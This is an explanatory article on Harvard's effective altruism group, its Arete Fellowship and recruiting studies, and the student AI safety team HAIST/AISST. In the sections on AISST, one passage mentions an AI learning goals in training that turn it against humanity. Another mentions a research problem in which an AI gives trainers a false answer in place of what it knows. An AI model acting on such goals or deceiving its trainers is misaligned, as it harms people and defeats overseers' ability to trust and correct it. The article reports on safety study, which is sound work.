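# Harvard Effective Altruism and the Harvard AI Safety Team

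## What is Harvard Effective Altruism, and how did it grow?

Harvard Effective Altruism is a student group at Harvard University, founded in 2012, that studies and promotes effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and to act on them. Students at other universities copied the group's recruiting methods, especially its introductory course, the Arete Fellowship. In 2022, some of its organisers and members started the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST), a separate group that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Most of the record of Harvard Effective Altruism's first decade comes from people who ran it, so their explanations of their own success warrant some caution.

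### What effective altruists want, and why they recruit students

Much of the movement's moral starting point comes from the philosopher Peter Singer. In *How Philosophy Made My Life Awesome*, a 2013 column for the student newspaper, Ben Kuhn retold the argument as he had heard it from Singer in high school. If you are walking to work in a new $500 suit and see a child drowning in a pond, you should obviously wade in, even though it will ruin the suit. Singer then said that a $500 donation can save a child's life in Africa, and asked why it should matter where the child is.

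Effective altruists also care about measurement. Charities differ enormously in how much good they do per dollar, and GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded in 2007, tries to tell donors which ones work. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours (named after the hours in a typical working life) applies the same thinking to jobs. It concluded early on that a financier who gives away most of a large salary might do more good than a charity worker, because the donations could pay for several charity workers.

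In the Harvard Political Review's *The New Social Movement of our Generation* (2015), one of the group's organisers named three favoured causes: global poverty, animal welfare and existential risk. An existential risk is the risk of an event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and the article listed AI, pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and catastrophic climate change. The three causes are connected by impartiality, the idea that a stranger's good counts as much as your own, and perhaps so does that of an animal or someone born in a thousand years. Results are much easier to check for some of this work than for the rest, since researchers can run a trial of malaria nets but not of human extinction.

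The case for recruiting at universities is mostly about careers. *Building a campus EA group in no time*, a guide written with Princeton in mind, argues that students are open-minded, that few have a mortgage, and that an organiser who steers one person into an impactful career may have doubled their own lifetime impact. This holds only if the recruit would not have found the career anyway. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports EA groups, likewise stresses in *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* that groups reach people "at a very valuable stage in their careers".

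### A membership of one

The group was first called Harvard High-Impact Philanthropy, a name still in use in October 2013. Ben Kuhn joined in the spring of his first year, after two local donors, Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise, introduced him to the students then running it. Almost all of those students promptly left. In the interview *Ben Kuhn on the effective altruist movement*, he said that he "ended up becoming president" and that the group's future remained uncertain until another student, John Sturm, got it to actually do things.

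In a 2014 guide for other organisers, Kuhn describes taking the group from one member to a board of ten, with scores more regularly attending talks. He warns that he has run only one group and that his lessons may not apply at other schools. He considers having two presidents "far and away the most important factor". Working alone, he would start a project enthusiastically, hit a problem, lose heart and let everything stop. Sturm took on at least half the work and kept going when Kuhn was demoralised. Sturm turned up at events and took the initiative without Kuhn recruiting him for the role.

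The organisers also learned from failure. They spent three hours at a table at their first student activities fair and recruited one person who came to more than one meeting. Kuhn blamed his own embarrassment, which let students see that he found the idea of maximising the good slightly crazy. People were far more interested when he later walked up to them in a dining hall, held out a dollar bill and asked which charity they wanted to give it to.

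He found speakers largely through cold emails. About 20% of the people he and Sturm wrote to gave a talk, a rate he credits partly to Harvard's name. He used software that returned each unanswered email to his inbox after a week, and set himself targets for good emails sent because counting replies was too discouraging. In one year the group hosted more than ten speakers, including Singer and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its faculty adviser, the bioethicist Nir Eyal, suggested speakers and made introductions, and a local supporter promised back-up money for speakers' travel.

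Kuhn writes that the philanthropy fellowship "really got our membership going". The organisers first lined up speakers, about a semester ahead, and found an anonymous donor to match whatever the fellows would raise. At the year's opening events they announced a programme of talks and dinners with the speakers, ending in a fundraiser. Students had to apply, and the organisers advertised the programme on every mailing list that would accept the announcement. They then interviewed the plausible applicants individually and explained what attendance they expected. They turned away very few people, mainly those who had come to promote their own charities.

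Kuhn offers three guesses at why this produced a core of students who came to nearly everything. The talks were public but the dinners were for fellows only, and dinner with Peter Singer is an incentive. People value what seems hard to get into, "even if it isn't". Students who commit at the start of term, before coursework piles up, tend to keep the commitment. He says he has not tested any of these guesses. He does not consider that students willing to fill in a form, sit an interview and promise a term's attendance were probably keen already, so the application may have selected keen students more than it made students keen. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much each explanation contributed.

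Kuhn also observed that fellows kept asking for more purely social events, which he thinks the organisers consistently undervalued, and that the group did not press students to give their own money for fear of scaring them off. These observations don't quite fit the group's reputation for relentless, efficient recruiting.

### The Giving Game test

The dollar-bill approach was a version of the Giving Game, in which an organiser supplies the money and the player picks a charity. It is easy to turn into an experiment, and in spring 2014 the fellows did so. Harvard Effective Altruism's *HEA's Spring 2014 research* (2014) describes the set-up. Students leaving Annenberg, the dining hall used mostly by freshmen, got a dollar to give away on a laptop, which showed each of them one of three sets of charities at random:

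- three global poverty charities (the Against Malaria Foundation, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative and GiveDirectly), with a few lines on each;
- the same three, with an extra line on cost-effectiveness;
- a "speculative" set, which kept the malaria charity but replaced the others with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on existential risk from AI, and 80,000 Hours, a "meta" charity that builds up the movement itself.

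Afterwards, a group member asked each student to explain their choice, told them about the group and invited them to join its email list.

| Set shown | Students | Joined the group's list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty charities | 58 | 36 | 62.1% |
| Poverty charities with cost-effectiveness | 59 | 28 | 47.5% |
| Speculative set | 62 | 26 | 41.9% |

Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between the first and third rows about 3% of the time (p = 0.03). The drop in the second row could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). It may also have happened because the longer descriptions bored people, which the organisers admitted was a flaw in their design.

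This is good work for a student club. The random assignment is a strength, and the research group Rethink Priorities complained in a much later set of pilot studies, *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, that the movement had argued about how to present itself almost entirely without data. But the main result is fragile, since the same test would give a p-value of about 0.10 if two fewer students in the first group had signed up. The organisers made four comparisons, including sign-ups for a second charity's list, and only one was significant at the usual 0.05 level. The person making the pitch had just heard which charity the student chose and why, which could have made the pitch warmer or cooler. Because the speculative set changed two charities at once, the test cannot show whether AI risk or 80,000 Hours put people off.

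It also measured only whether people gave an email address as they left lunch. A pitch that gets a third fewer sign-ups could still attract more of the few people who stay for years, whom later organisers cared about most.

### From a crowded hall to the "core"

By spring 2015 the fellowship had enough applicants to be truly selective, with 67 students applying for 24 places. A talk by Singer on April 12, which opened Harvard's first Effective Altruism Week, had drawn over 1,500 RSVPs weeks in advance, and the organisers booked a second lecture hall for the overflow. These numbers come from the organiser writing in the Harvard Political Review, who called the movement at Harvard "a resounding success by any measure", and they are partly due to Singer's fame. When Elie Hassenfeld, a co-founder of GiveWell, spoke for the group that December, The Harvard Crimson (2015) reported a "small audience".

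The group's programme included existential risk early on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes about the dangers of superintelligent AI, gave the first talk of autumn 2014. Ales Flidr, who succeeded Kuhn as co-president, said at the time that the group's organisers were volunteering for the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with such risks, and helping to found groups at MIT and Tufts.

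The group also spread into Harvard's graduate schools. In a 2018 review of EA activity in the Boston area, Baron and Beal counted active groups in four of the twelve schools: arts and sciences, business, law and government. An umbrella body, the Harvard University Effective Altruism Student Group, coordinated them under Cullen O'Keefe, a law student. It is unclear whether it also covered undergraduates, because Baron and Beal include them but O'Keefe's strategy document covers every school except the College. Volunteers did all of this in their spare time, with some student activity funding from the universities.

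The graduate groups had their own programmes. Seventeen students took the first Agathon Career Fellowship, which consisted of four two-hour sessions based on the 80,000 Hours career guide. The umbrella body ran the Philanthropy Advisory Fellowship, which had little in common with Kuhn's fellowship beyond the name. Its fellows worked as unpaid consultants to large donors. The Harvard University Effective Altruism Student Group's *Join the Philanthropy Advisory Fellowship* (2018) describes an autumn schedule of weekly meetings, a month of background research and a training weekend on Cape Cod, after which teams were assigned to projects. One team advised a billionaire family's foundation on improving Brazil's long-term future. Another helped Indian philanthropists pick effective charities, and a third worked on a college course first designed for the foundation of Eric Schmidt, the former head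 of Google.

Meanwhile, the organisers were changing their minds about what a student group is for. Flidr and James Aung, who had led the Oxford group, wrote a set of heuristics for organisers, which they said were based on anecdotes rather than systematic data. They advised making one-to-one conversations the default activity and judging other projects against them, so that a project that takes seven hours should do at least as much good as seven such conversations. They also advised against teaching EA at all, because better material exists online and an organiser does more good by pointing each person to the right piece of it.

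O'Keefe set out a strategy for the group in *A Vision for Harvard EA, 2018–19*. He argued that EA organisations lacked people more than money, citing a survey in which they said they would want $250,000 to give up their latest junior hire for three years. That figure applies to people employers had already chosen, so it may be a poor guide to the value of the average student at a talk. O'Keefe concluded that most of the group's value would come from "Core EAs", roughly people who give EA considerations at least 80% of the weight in choosing a career. He thought Harvard students were promising because they had flexible careers, connections and high expected earnings. He pictured a funnel that started with introductory events, followed by one-to-one meetings, then friendship and career planning for the committed. He thought getting a few people all the way through mattered more than moving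 everyone one step.

This meant less work on donation pledges, although O'Keefe had come to EA through pledge work on global poverty. It also meant following CEA in putting the long-term future first, "without marginalizing or eschewing short-term causes". Holly Elmore, another Harvard organiser, was uneasy about the plan. In comments that O'Keefe printed in a footnote, she wrote that it "seems to make EA into a secret society", and that Harvard's groups had been strongest when they did a lot in public. She thought wide outreach might also find more potential core members. O'Keefe largely agreed that public work had value but still gave it lower priority. Neither had data that could settle the disagreement, and the limited Giving Game result concerned only the first stage of outreach.

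### After FTX

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed amid allegations of fraud. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the effective altruism movement's most famous donor. A few months later, *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, a 2023 Crimson feature by student journalists Scott and Wall-Feng, examined the undergraduate group. The group was not visibly shrinking, though the reporters had no counts from before the collapse for comparison. Its president, Nikola Jurkovic, guessed that 20 to 50 students took part in regular programming. Around 40 had joined the introductory fellowship the previous autumn.

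The complaint about priorities came from Zazie Huml, the group's own board member for global health. On joining, Huml had found "no major initiative" in that field and only a couple of people working on animals. "It was only focused on longtermism and AI", Huml recalled, longtermism being the view that people who will live in the future matter as much as people alive now. Jurkovic replied that the group tried not to present "unfairly biased opinions" about any problem, but guessed that more members worked on AI than on anything else. Huml stayed because someone explained that there would be resources for anyone who took the initiative, and later ran a study of lead exposure in poorer countries. Members could therefore pursue other causes, but the group had not done well at keeping O'Keefe's promise not to marginalise them.

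The group's spending was also contentious. Most of its money came from larger EA bodies such as Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2022 part of one grant paid for a weekend retreat at a venue that charges about $5,000 a night. Scott and Wall-Feng compared this with a GiveWell figure implying that $10,000 to a malaria charity could save five lives. The organisers were aware of the problem and asked on their feedback form how uncomfortable the spending had made people feel. Trevor Levin, co-president of the university-wide group, compared it to what companies spend on recruitment, and said that some problems, AI safety above all, are "much more talent-constrained than money-constrained". Daniela Shuman, who co-chaired the fellowship, thought $1,000 would be well spent if it moved five able people from AI research into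 AI safety research.

That defence is coherent and would justify quite lavish spending if the numbers were right, but it depends entirely on those numbers, and nobody supplied them. Levin could only guess that several people had joined because of a retreat.

Some students objected to the conclusions of EA's reasoning. Harold Klapper, a former fellow, described a debate at a Boston-area event over whether to kill all wild animals because their lives are bad on balance. He said that buying into a whole movement gets you "really wacky" answers. EA's reasoning had also changed the plans of another former fellow, Jōsh Mysoré, who loved poetry but planned to study computer science and linguistics because he did not think poetry would do people good. Joshua Greene, the psychologist who had become the group's faculty adviser, rejected the picture of EA as cold calculation and said that utilitarianism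 is about "everything that makes life worth living". Andrew Garber, who had led fellowship sections, said that EA is more a question than any one answer.

The feature also covered two scandals in the wider movement. One was an old racist email by Bostrom, whose apology left open whether races differ genetically in intelligence. One of the group's reading programmes included four of his works. The other was a Time investigation in which seven women described sexual harassment, coercion or assault in EA circles. Jurkovic wrote that members were upset by both scandals and were working out how to be more welcoming to women and people of color. The organisers acknowledged that more men than women applied to the fellowship, but they kept no demographic records to show how many more.

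### What the group runs now

The undergraduate branch, long known as Harvard College Effective Altruism, now calls itself Harvard Undergraduate Effective Altruism. In autumn 2025 it ran the Arete Fellowship as seven two-hour sessions, open to students of any Harvard school. As of January 2026, its website sets out a four-step plan that O'Keefe would recognise: interest students, train them, see them graduate committed to EA careers, and so "expand the pipeline" of people working on the largest problems. None of the steps mentions giving money, although the group dates the plan to 2014, when its main programme still ended in a fundraiser.

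The main addition is the Impact Research Initiative, run jointly with students at MIT. Over eight weeks, teams of two or three undergraduates write a paper of about ten pages under a volunteer mentor, and the best paper wins $1,500. Lincoln Duckson, who directs the programme, writes in *Harvard-MIT Impact Research Initiative Mentor Search* that mentors propose the questions and give about 20 hours a semester. Duckson wants the papers to be useful to someone besides the students who write them. Of the programme's twelve fields, global health and animal welfare have one each, while AI is split into several, including technical AI safety, AI governance, the economics of AI and digital minds. Harvard Undergraduate Effective Altruism also holds weekly themed dinners and regular Sunday socials that draw people from around ten universities.

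## How does the Arete Fellowship work, and why did other campuses copy it?

The Arete Fellowship is a reading and discussion course for students new to effective altruism. Many EA groups run something similar, usually for six to ten weeks in groups of three to ten, according to the *Introductory fellowship* page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Harvard's group had run a fellowship since its early days, when the group centred on speakers and a fundraiser. By spring 2018 the fellowship had no central organisation and its materials were in poor order. That summer the board put an undergraduate, Stephen Casper, in charge. He archived the old materials, wrote new ones from scratch and named the programme Arete (pronounced AIR-uh-tay), after a Greek word for excellence or virtue.

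### The original nine weeks

Students competed for places through a written application. According to Baron and Beal, Casper wrote each accepted applicant a personal letter that drew on their answers, and tried to have a one-to-one dinner with every fellow. Each week the fellows read for about an hour, filled in a short online form and met for an hour's discussion over dinner. The fellowship also included socials, one-to-one meetings, a giving game and a blog post.

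Calling the programme a "fellowship" helped recruit students. Elmore, who helped run a sister programme for graduate students, explains that at Harvard the word implies only an application and several compulsory meetings. Organisers used it as often as possible because it looks better on a CV than "club" or "reading group". But Harrison (2022), in *EA Groups Should Rename Intro Fellowships for Better Clarity*, complained that the term can sound religious or "inaccurately prestigious", and suggested alternatives such as "seminar".

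Students at Brown University planned a for-credit course with a similar syllabus for spring 2020. Whitaker, in *A semester long course in EA*, says the organisers built it on Casper's curriculum. The course starts with the principles of EA and then its tools, above all a test of whether a problem is large, tractable (extra effort would make a difference) and uncrowded (few people already work on it). Moral psychology, philosophical objections and careers come next, followed by the causes themselves: human suffering, animal suffering, economic progress and existential risk.

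AI gets part of one week in Brown's course, which it shares with climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. The main reading on it is by Dylan Matthews, a journalist who was very sceptical about AI risk in 2015 but later changed his mind. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is optional, while a 160-page book on economic growth is required in full. Brown's course is not an exact copy, since its organisers were reworking the week on suffering after Arete students kept asking what consciousness is. But it suggests that the early Arete Fellowship was not mainly about AI.

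By spring 2023 the Harvard programme spent the fifth of its seven weeks on longtermism, and its syllabus included a warning that AI systems "don't always do what their developers intend". Two reporters, Scott and Wall-Feng, sat in on the second week that term, on global health. Three fellows were there at the start, and a fourth arrived halfway through. The two student leaders asked the fellows to define terms from the readings, such as "counterfactual impact" (what happens because you act, compared with what would have happened anyway), and then to choose which of GiveWell's top four charities they would give to. One chose a programme that pays caregivers in Nigeria to get babies vaccinated. Another wondered whether communities could grow vegetables rich in vitamin A instead of receiving supplements. The reporters thought it felt like an ordinary class section. At the end of the programme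 each fellow got a $10 gift card to give to charity, and a second one if they gave $10 of their own.

Casper put the curriculum, a guide to running the fellowship and a detailed handover document in a shared folder, free for any EA group to use. This addressed a weakness of student groups. Baron and Beal observe that student leaders are always fairly inexperienced and leave once they become good at the job, and that a group without a competent successor can collapse. Casper thought that anyone generally familiar with EA could lead the discussions if they were willing to learn the curriculum.

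That was a little optimistic, because the folder could spare a new organiser most of the planning, but somebody still had to know the material. *A need for final chapter revision in Intro EA Fellowship*, a 2022 critique by an anonymous organiser, found that Harvard's discussion guide covered how to end the course more completely than another syllabus did, but said it relied on a leader who knew EA well. One instruction is to provide the "necessary reflection and discussion" for fellows to have the biggest impact possible, which gives little help to a leader who doesn't already know how to do that.

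### Who finished, and who stayed

The organisers reported that 43 of Harvard's 45 fellows in 2018–19 completed the programme, and that about half were still involved in the club afterwards "with varying degrees of activity". Many of the spring applicants had heard about the fellowship from a friend who took part in the autumn.

MIT's first results were weaker. Baron and Beal report that 68% of its fellows finished, and that 85% of those said they would be interested in working with the fellowship or the MIT group in future. They attach an "obvious selection bias warning" to the second figure, which leaves out everyone who quit. At most 58% of the people who started said yes, and saying yes to a survey is easy. Harvard also ran a survey, but the organisers discarded it because so few fellows answered.

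I would not read much into the gap between the two campuses, which could reflect Casper's letters and dinners, the students or chance.

Neither campus had a comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the students who stayed would have joined anyway. Organisers at both also found it hard to move people from the fellowship into more active roles.

### How far it spread

Other groups adopted the programme in its first year, when there were few results to judge it by. Baron and Beal's review of 2018 lists MIT, Duke and the University of Houston alongside Harvard. These groups got a ready-made course that volunteers could run in their spare time, though it was still under heavy revision. By August 2019, groups at Stanford, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Minerva had also adopted it, and at least seven more in the US and Canada planned to start that autumn.

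Some campuses borrowed directly from Harvard. The application form from Vanderbilt EA (2020) reuses Harvard's introductory text, including the pronunciation of "Arete", with an added note that the organisers judge the essays without seeing names or backgrounds. Effective Altruism Duke (2021) advertised its fourth round as part of a programme "now offered at dozens of universities across the world". In 2022 Minerva's group ran the fellowship in person in Taipei and online for students in San Francisco and Buenos Aires, according to Minerva University's *Student Initiative* (2022).

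The name "Arete Fellowship" probably spread more widely than Harvard's syllabus. Buhl and Tan (2022), in *A collection of resources for Intro Fellowship organisers*, list two main curricula: Harvard's nine-week one, which many groups had run, and an eight-week one that the Oxford group developed with CEA. They recommend the Oxford one to first-time organisers, and CEA's online courses used it too. But Lin (2021), in *We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships*, treats "Arete Fellowship" as another name for any introductory EA fellowship.

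Columbia, for example, was probably teaching CEA's course under Harvard's title. Dave Banerjee, a former president of its EA group, has described an eight-week Arete Fellowship whose opening topics match those of the *Introductory Fellowship* at Williams College, which doesn't use the Arete name. He also identifies the syllabus as the EA Handbook, a collection of readings that CEA publishes. Columbia still used the title in autumn 2025, when Columbia EA (2025) offered eight one-hour discussions in groups of three to five, each followed by an optional free dinner. The application took about six minutes.

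Harvard EA now runs a seven-week version of the fellowship, with five to eight participants in each section and around half of every meeting set aside for reading. In 2026 Harvard was also among the universities testing a virtual summer fellowship for incoming students. Bluhm (2026), in *College students*, says that Yale tried this in 2025 with promising results and that Princeton had over 130 sign-ups for its first attempt. Part of the appeal is that incoming students don't yet have ties to other clubs.

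### Does it help to be selective?

Yale had its own fellowship, based largely on a version by an organiser named Joshua Monrad. For years, Yale's organisers were the main advocates of turning applicants away. They thought that a small, keen group would have better attendance and form closer friendships, and that fellows would try harder if they knew they had taken somebody else's place.

Results from the summer of 2020 seemed to support this. According to McCurdy (2020), in *Summer 2020 Virtual Fellowship Retrospective*, four organisers chose 16 people from 80 applicants to a joint online programme with McGill and Northeastern. They scored applications on qualities such as altruism, open-mindedness and enthusiasm, then held interviews of 30 to 45 minutes. One person withdrew before the start and the other 15 finished, with average attendance of 95%. Ten of them joined the boards of their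 campus groups. McCurdy attributed the results partly to selection, but also noted that students stuck at home during the pandemic had plenty of time and wanted company.

A few months later, in January 2021, the same group checked whether its interview scores had predicted how involved fellows became. McCurdy and Woodside ranked the fellows in each of four cohorts by later involvement, from dropping out at the bottom to becoming president of the Yale group at the top. They compared this with the ranking by interview score using Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The results for the four cohorts were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07, and some of the most engaged members had barely been admitted.

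Readers quickly pointed out that McCurdy and Woodside could only study people they had admitted, all of whom had fairly high scores. One commenter wrote that height is a poor predictor of who is best among professional basketball players, but teams are still right to pick tall players. McCurdy and Woodside replied that scores varied more in the two spring rounds, because they had admitted most of the people they interviewed. They could not add the rejected applicants to the analysis, because the fellowship itself gets people involved. They knew of about three rejected applicants who had later become involved, all of whom had reapplied and completed the fellowship.

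The cohorts also had only around 15 people each. At that size, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a modest one could easily go unnoticed. Still, the four results averaged almost exactly zero, which is little evidence that so many interviews were worthwhile. Organisers at the London School of Economics repeated the exercise and found that total application scores did not predict engagement there either, although they did predict how well people contributed to discussions. Some individual scores looked more useful than the total.

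Yale withdrew its advice to be selective. It planned to accept everyone above a basic standard and to promise a later place to anyone it had no room for. But it kept the application and interview, partly because they might make the fellowship feel selective even when it wasn't. This is close to Kuhn's earlier guess that people value what seems hard to get into. The Yale data are evidence about whether organisers can pick the right people, but they don't test Kuhn's guess or whether the effort of applying makes people more committed.

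### The version for graduate students

Harvard's graduate arts and sciences group launched the Agathon Career Fellowship in autumn 2018, following Arete's example in giving it a Greek name and a formal tone. Chris Bakerlee wrote most of the curriculum, and Elmore and Elliot Glazer ran the fellowship with him. Forty-four people applied. The application had four non-biographical questions, two of which required applicants to name an issue on which they held a strong opinion and then argue the opposing view as if they believed it.

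Fellows spent the first three evenings going through the 80,000 Hours career guide. On the fourth, they split into groups of three and spent 20 minutes on each person's career, which Elmore says was very well received. They then had half-hour meetings with an organiser. The only expense was $800 for vegan dinners, which CEA paid for.

Elmore described several problems in an unusually frank post-mortem. The organisers had admitted people with very different levels of knowledge, so one fellow left after the first meeting because it was too basic, while others were still catching up at the last. The career guide suited undergraduates better than graduate students, who had more history and attachments to give up. The most serious problem was the pitch. Harvard GSAS Effective Altruism's *Apply for the Agathon Career Fellowship* offered help with building "a satisfying career" that also did the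 most good, and its first sample question was what makes a dream job. But the sessions soon turned to which careers do the most good. The guide linked satisfaction to doing good by claiming that helping others is what makes people happy, which came across as a convenient assertion. "I felt like I was selling a bill of goods", wrote Elmore, who planned to advertise any future round as a fellowship about doing good.

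Seven of the 15 fellows answered the exit survey, and five answered a follow-up nine months later. One had started looking outside academia because of the fellowship. Another, who was already leaning towards a change, had taken a job applying behavioural science to government decisions. The fellowship did affect these two people, but the fellows who got nothing out of it may well be the ones who didn't reply.

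### Teaching or persuading?

In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, Banerjee (2023) makes a harsher version of Elmore's complaint. He took the Arete Fellowship at Columbia in his first year and loved it. Three months after getting involved, he was in San Francisco for an EA conference and then a retreat, where almost everyone told him AI safety was the most important problem. He went home believing it, but concluded several months later that he had accepted the idea for bad reasons.

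By then Banerjee was running the group. In the last week of a section he led, he asked the five participants which problem was most pressing. Two said AI safety, though neither had any background in AI. He encouraged those two to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships, and did not follow up with the other three. In what he admits is an exaggeration, he describes the course as building from charity and animals to doom, followed by a week in which fellows may say what they think and the leader lectures anyone who disagrees.

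Banerjee argues that enthusiastic leaders and social pressure talk students into believing things they haven't examined. He also argues that students who like the weeks on extinction and AI stay, while those who came for global health or animals decide the group isn't for them. This sorting could fill a group with people worried about AI even if the course changed nobody's mind. Banerjee partly concedes this, since he suspects that he overrates the influence of leaders and that most committed members arrived with views close to EA's. Zazie Huml's early impression of Harvard's group, that it was "not my community", also fits the sorting explanation better than the persuasion one.

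Organisers would need to survey everyone before and after, including those who leave, to tell the two apart. McCurdy's team surveyed its 15 fellows in 2020. The only statistically significant change was that more fellows strongly agreed that more people should work on biosecurity, and the survey had so many questions that one such result could be luck. Scott and Wall-Feng watched an open-ended discussion at Harvard, which is some evidence against Banerjee's picture. But a fellowship chair had suggested that they come to the global health week, and they did not see how leaders handled the week on longtermism.

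Other critics wanted nearly the opposite. Lin thought organisers had become stuck on the eight-week format and called for more immersive programmes that let keen students move as fast as they liked. Banerjee thought immersion was much of the problem, because nobody at a five-day retreat has time to go away and read the counterarguments.

The replies to Banerjee were mostly sympathetic. The head of CEA's university groups team said that one of the most common reasons for declining to support a group was that its organisers agreed with EA ideas without understanding them. But she defended retreats as a rare chance for students to think about big ideas and how to act on them. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, said he had felt similar social pressure. He also said that a local group can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than people who have thought hard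 and reached their own conclusions. His main suggestion was that AI safety should have its own movement, so that it would not end up "eating EA". Another commenter objected that people who reach AI safety through EA's principles belong in EA. Harvard students had started a separate AI safety group more than a year earlier.

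## Why did Harvard students start a separate AI safety group, and what does it do?

AI safety is research and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Alignment, its technical core, aims to make AI systems do what people intend. *Our Mission*, by the Harvard group AISST, describes the harms the group worries about: someone could use AI to design a deadlier chemical or biological weapon, people could delegate so many decisions to AI that they can no longer steer events, or an AI could learn goals in training that conflict with human values and turn against humanity.

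HAIST began in spring 2022 and now calls itself the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). Its founder, undergraduate Alexander (Xander) Davies, had come across arguments about the dangers of powerful AI while doing machine learning research. In March 2023, Davies told The Harvard Crimson that HAIST was an attempt to create the community "I wish I'd had" when first getting interested in the subject.

The new group had close ties to Harvard Effective Altruism. Davies said HAIST would not have happened without Fiona Pollack, Trevor Levin and Nikola Jurkovic. Levin and Jurkovic helped lead Harvard's EA groups. Stephen Casper, who had rebuilt the Arete Fellowship as an undergraduate, joined HAIST as a graduate student at MIT.

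### Dinner and silent reading

For a full semester before HAIST started, organisers handed out copies of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and ran reading groups and weekly dinners. Davies then individually emailed the people known to be interested in AI safety and followed up with each one. Nearly all of them joined.

They met on Mondays from 5:30 to 7:30, with dinner. Nobody had to prepare, because the group spent about half of each meeting reading in silence and then discussed what it had read. Davies thought this made meetings easier to plan and improved the discussions, since everyone had done the reading. The Arete Fellowship now includes reading time in its meetings too.

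The material was fairly advanced. It covered interpretability, which means working out what is going on inside a neural network, and "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when a false answer might satisfy its trainers just as well. Davies thought the choice of readings mattered less than meeting and learning something together, but doubted that the format would have worked without a few members who already knew the field. Guest lectures were optional extras, useful mostly for showing newcomers that AI safety researchers exist.

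Davies attributed much of the group's success to small things, such as messaging members before meetings, serving good food and booking a fancy room. Kuhn had given similarly practical advice in the early days of Harvard Effective Altruism.

After three months HAIST had more than 15 active members. Nearly all of them were seriously considering a career in AI safety, but considering one was the condition for joining, so this isn't evidence that the meetings increased their interest. HAIST did get interested students to turn up every week in its first semester.

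### Why not stay inside effective altruism?

The founders thought a separate group would have a clearer mission and could attract people with different motives. A student fascinated by neural networks could join without having a view on malaria nets or animal welfare. The founders wanted members to see AI safety as one of the most interesting problems, and not only as a way to do the most good, so they filled the website and meetings with research and said relatively little about existential risk. They expected research to give members the skills and credibility to get jobs in the field. They also thought working on the problem would be better for morale than sitting around talking about scary things.

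A separate group also partly answers Banerjee's complaint that introductory EA courses steer students towards AI, because students who join an AI safety team expect to discuss AI. But if the group exists to prevent a catastrophe, playing down existential risk creates a milder version of the same problem. AISST and its sister group at MIT, MIT AI Alignment, now describe the risk more bluntly. AISST's mission statement mentions catastrophic risk in its first sentence, and MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA* describes the group as a club for people "worried about human extinction due to AI".

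It is hard to tell whether the technical pitch worked, because HAIST's first members had already been through a semester of outreach about existential risk. An EA Forum reader who had previously argued for this kind of pitch asked Davies how things would have gone without that outreach.

Members also still made moral appeals to each other. In *Strategic Planning*, Harvard Magazine's 2024 profile of the member and chess master Naomi Bashkansky, another member, Gabriel Wu, recalls a conversation with Bashkansky from the year before. Wu had admitted to being unable to imagine leaving the path to an academic career. Bashkansky replied that the few people with the power to make a difference had a duty to do so, even if academia would be more comfortable. Wu went on to direct AISST and planned a career in AI safety. The public record contains little stronger evidence of the group changing someone's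 plans.

The founders admitted that HAIST could do harm. It might introduce AI to students who would later help build dangerous systems, or it might speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can. It might also get more people at Harvard excited about AGI, with unpredictable results. Their main precaution was to reserve advanced engineering training for students who had completed an introductory course, or the equivalent, that covered the risks.

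That seems sensible but weak, since a course can explain the risks but can't decide where its graduates work. Some have gone to the companies building the most powerful systems. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the employers of MAIA's members and alumni. This could be a success or the harm the founders feared, depending on what those people do there and whether safety work inside a company makes its products safer or mostly helps it build them faster. Max Nadeau, HAIST's deputy director, warned in the Crimson that competition between AI developers could become "a race to the bottom". The worry about drawing attention to AGI soon mattered less, because a student club could hardly add much to the excitement after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

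### From HAIST to AISST

HAIST expanded in autumn 2022. By March 2023 it had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, and roughly 50 other students were in its fellowship. Its research projects included new ways to detect abnormal AI behavior. The group changed its name within the following year. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — Harvard AI Safety Team*, a grant notice from November 2023, used the old name, and Harvard Magazine used the new one by March 2024. The group's web address is still haist.ai.

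By then AISST had about 60 undergraduate and graduate members and an office overlooking Harvard Square, but Harvard had not yet recognised it as a student organisation. Around spring 2025 AISST reported about 95 members from Harvard College and the schools of engineering, arts and sciences, government, law and business. It told applicants that it had "a high bar for membership".

Most people start with one of two introductory fellowships. The technical one lasts eight weeks and is for people who already know the basics of machine learning. Members with research experience lead small groups that meet for two hours a week over lunch or dinner. They cover forecasts of AI progress, how companies train language models, why good training may not guarantee good behaviour, and current plans for keeping very capable systems safe. According to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*,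 over a hundred people have applied each semester and AISST has accepted around half. Those figures may be out of date, because the page advertises the spring 2026 round but lists past rounds only up to autumn 2023.

The policy fellowship has the same length and format and, according to AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*, a similar acceptance rate. It requires no technical background. Fellows discuss, for example, how regulators could check AI systems for dangerous abilities, or whether special features in computer chips could stop criminals or reckless governments from building powerful AI. In summer 2025 AISST also offered online groups, which met for one hour and did the reading beforehand. The policy fellowship was still running in autumn 2026.

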